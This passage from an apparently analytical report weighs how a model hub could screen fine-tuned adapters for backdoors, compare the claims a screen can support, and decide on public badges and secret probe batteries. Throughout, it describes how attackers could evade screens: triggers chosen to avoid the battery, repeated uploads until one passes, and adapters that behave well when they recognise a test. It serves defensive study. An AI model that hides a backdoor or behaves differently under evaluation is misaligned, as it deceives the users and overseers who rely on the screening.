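A hub could also concentrate its screening on the most downloaded files. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of its models have fewer than 200 downloads, and that the top 200 account for 49.6% of all downloads. Microsoft does something similar in its Foundry service, where it offers malware scans for what it calls high-visibility models. But Hugging Face's figures cover all models, and the most popular are unlikely to be adapters. Interest in a new model also peaks almost immediately after its release, so a hub that waited for an adapter to become popular would often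 test it too late. Screening by popularity could also miss an adapter meant to defraud one particular company, because the attacker needs only one download.

### Four statements a hub could make

A hub could make several different statements after screening an adapter. The table compares them by the evidence the hub would have, the attackers they cover, and the events that would make them out of date.

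| Statement | What backs it | Attackers it covers | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| This file is safe to load. | A format without executable content, and file scans | Anyone who hides a program in the file | Someone changes the file or finds a flaw in the software that loads it |
| These weights resemble those of known harmless adapters. | A weight detector's score, with error rates measured for this base model | People who train a backdoor in a familiar way and don't try to hide it | Training methods change, or attackers learn how to pass the detector |
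| No payload appeared on this named probe battery with this named base model. | A record of the run, which others can repeat if they have the battery | People whose trigger, or a close match, is in the battery | Someone changes the adapter, the base model, the surrounding instructions or the numerical precision, or loads another adapter alongside |
| This adapter has no backdoor. | Nothing a hub can currently do | Everyone | The model or its setup changes |

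The hub can truthfully make any of the first three statements because each describes a finite task it completed. It read a file, computed a score, or ran 1,000 prompts and looked at the answers. Someone with the same materials can repeat the work and find any mistakes.

The third statement needs the most care because it depends on what the hub counts as a payload. The ticket classifier's payload is also a normal answer, so the hub would have to count changed labels instead and publish how many it allowed.

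The fourth statement covers every possible input, and no procedure available to a hub could establish it. Verifiers can't handle networks of this size. An efficient procedure that only queries models can't distinguish honestly trained models from those that carry the signature check of Goldwasser and colleagues. No equally broad theorem applies to reading an adapter's weights, but the existing detectors measure only resemblance.

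No hub, standards body or security agency seems to have published agreed wording for the result of a behavioral screen. The closest statements are cautious. When Microsoft announced its trigger-recovery scanner, it wrote that "no complex system can guarantee elimination of every risk". It recommends using the scanner as one of several defenses, though it argues that a repeatable and auditable approach can substantially reduce the likelihood and impact of harmful behavior. Hugging Face describes its pickle lists as a best effort. The Coalition for Secure AI's signing scheme already has a place for claims about how a model scored on a test, so a hub could sign its own result along with the adapter's hash.

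For the ticket classifier, the signed record might read: "On 1 October 2026 we ran this file with this base model on 1,000 prompts from battery 12. No answer matched our list of payloads. We did not test other prompts, other base models or combinations with other adapters." The hub would list the hashes of the file and the base model beside the record. If the publisher uploaded a new version, its hash would not match, and the hub could automatically remove the record from the download page.

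Users have to make sure they run the same file the hub screened. Red Hat advises companies to request an adapter by its hash instead of by a label such as "latest", which may later point to a different file. A company that follows the label could run an adapter the hub has never screened while believing the old record still applies.

### What the limited statements achieve

A screen can stop people who copy a published attack without thinking about detection. An adapter trained to respond to "cf" or to Lelle's RFC phrase would probably fail a set of tests that included these well-known triggers. Like antivirus software, such a screen is useful even if experts get past it.

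A screen also makes an attack take more work, because the attacker has to find out how the screen works, train the adapter to pass, and check that the backdoor survives. How much more is uncertain. Evasion often weakened the backdoor in the tests by Sun and colleagues, but not in the one by Petrowitsch and colleagues, where a screen would have added perhaps a few hours of work.

Screening most clearly helps a hub decide which adapters to review first. If reviewers picked 2,010 of the 100,000 adapters at random, they would find 0.2 backdoored ones on average. Among the 2,010 that the screen flags, they would find up to 9.7, or about 48 times as many. The screen can therefore be very useful for prioritizing reviews even when nearly all the adapters it flags are false alarms.

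An adapter that passes is also less likely to have a backdoor than an unscreened one, provided that attackers haven't adapted to the screen. The screen in the example misses 0.3 of the 10 backdoored adapters on average and passes about 98,000 adapters in all, so the chance that a passing adapter has a backdoor is about one in 330,000, compared with one in 10,000 before screening. If all ten attackers have adapted and get through, the chance is one in 9,800, slightly higher than before screening, because the screen has removed 2,000 harmless adapters and no backdoored ones.

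### A public "passed" badge

Many users choose an adapter by its description and download count, neither of which is evidence about hidden triggers. A badge would give them a reason to prefer adapters that have passed some test. It would also push publishers to name the right base model and describe the task, if the hub refused to test adapters without that information. That alone might improve the hub, given what Aharon and colleagues found in their sample.

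The objection is that a label as short as "passed" encourages people to read it as the fourth statement in the table. An engineer who sees a green mark beside the ticket classifier may stop checking the refunds it approves, even though those checks were the better protection.

Attackers would want the badge because it would make a malicious adapter easier to spread and let them see whether their latest attempt had worked. Suppose each newly trained version has an independent 3% chance of slipping past the screen. The chance that at least one version passes is about 50% after 23 attempts, since 0.97^23 ≈ 0.5, and 95% after 100. At six and a half minutes of training per attempt, the time Red Hat needed for its small adapter, 23 attempts take about two and a half hours. A hub could limit how many versions an account submits and look closely at accounts that fail repeatedly, but attackers could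 easily open new accounts.

If the hub publicly marked adapters as "failed" with a 2% false positive rate, it would accuse about 2,000 honest publishers while exposing 10 dishonest ones. The hub would do better to keep a flag private until a person has examined it, and to tell the publisher how to appeal. It could hold back downloads during the review if the evidence were a harmful answer from the adapter and not just an odd score.

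On balance, the dated record is a better public notice than a badge. It lists the base model, the test battery and the date, and is less likely to reassure careless users. Few people will read it, but a hub could partly address that by showing the same short label beside every tested adapter, such as "tested on 1,000 prompts", with a link to the full record. Because the label doesn't call the adapter safe, it is accurate even if the prompts missed a backdoor.

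### Publishing or hiding the probe battery

A hub that names its test battery in a public record has to decide whether to publish the prompts. If it does, anyone can repeat the test, and researchers can point out the kinds of trigger the prompts miss. A company can run the same prompts on its own combination of base model and adapters, which the hub never tested. Honest publishers can fix accidental failures before they upload their adapters.

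If a hub makes its battery of test prompts public, a malicious publisher can choose a trigger that resembles none of them, or train the adapter to behave well on exactly those prompts. Lelle's detector worked best when the battery overlapped with the trigger, and an attacker who has seen the battery can avoid that overlap.

Lelle describes battery design as a matter of coverage, which is manageable if attackers favor a few common patterns, such as citations of technical standards, role-play prompts and claims to authority, and harder if they choose triggers to avoid the usual batteries. Keeping the battery secret helps most between these two cases, when an attacker wants to avoid the battery but has to guess what is in it. Secrecy makes no difference against a trigger that contains a digital signature.

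Keeping the test secret also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check a hidden test, so they have to take the hub's word that the test was thorough and that the adapter passed. The hub's staff could leak the prompts. Even without a leak, every pass or failure gives the attacker a little information, as the calculation for repeated uploads shows.

The test prompts would also have to look like normal use. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite evidence that open-weight models can behave differently when they seem to recognize a test, and that larger models do this more. They suggest that a malicious adapter might therefore hide its backdoor during an evaluation. Their experiments don't test that idea, but an attacker could train an adapter to behave well on prompts in a recognizable test format. If every test prompt began with the same wording, an attacker who had seen one could easily evade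 the others, even if those were kept secret.

A hub could keep each battery of test prompts secret only while using it. It would publish the battery's hash on the first day, then switch to a new battery after a few months and release the old one. Anyone could then check the released prompts against the hash and repeat the tests. Rerunning 100,000 adapters on a new battery would cost another $3,300, or about $13,000 a year with four changes. Attackers would learn from the released batteries how the hub tests adapters, so each new battery would need different kinds of prompts, not just new wording.

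Until the hub released the secret prompts, users would have to trust it on the third statement in the table. The hub could also run a public set of prompts and report those results separately, so that users could repeat at least that part of the test on the day they downloaded the adapter.
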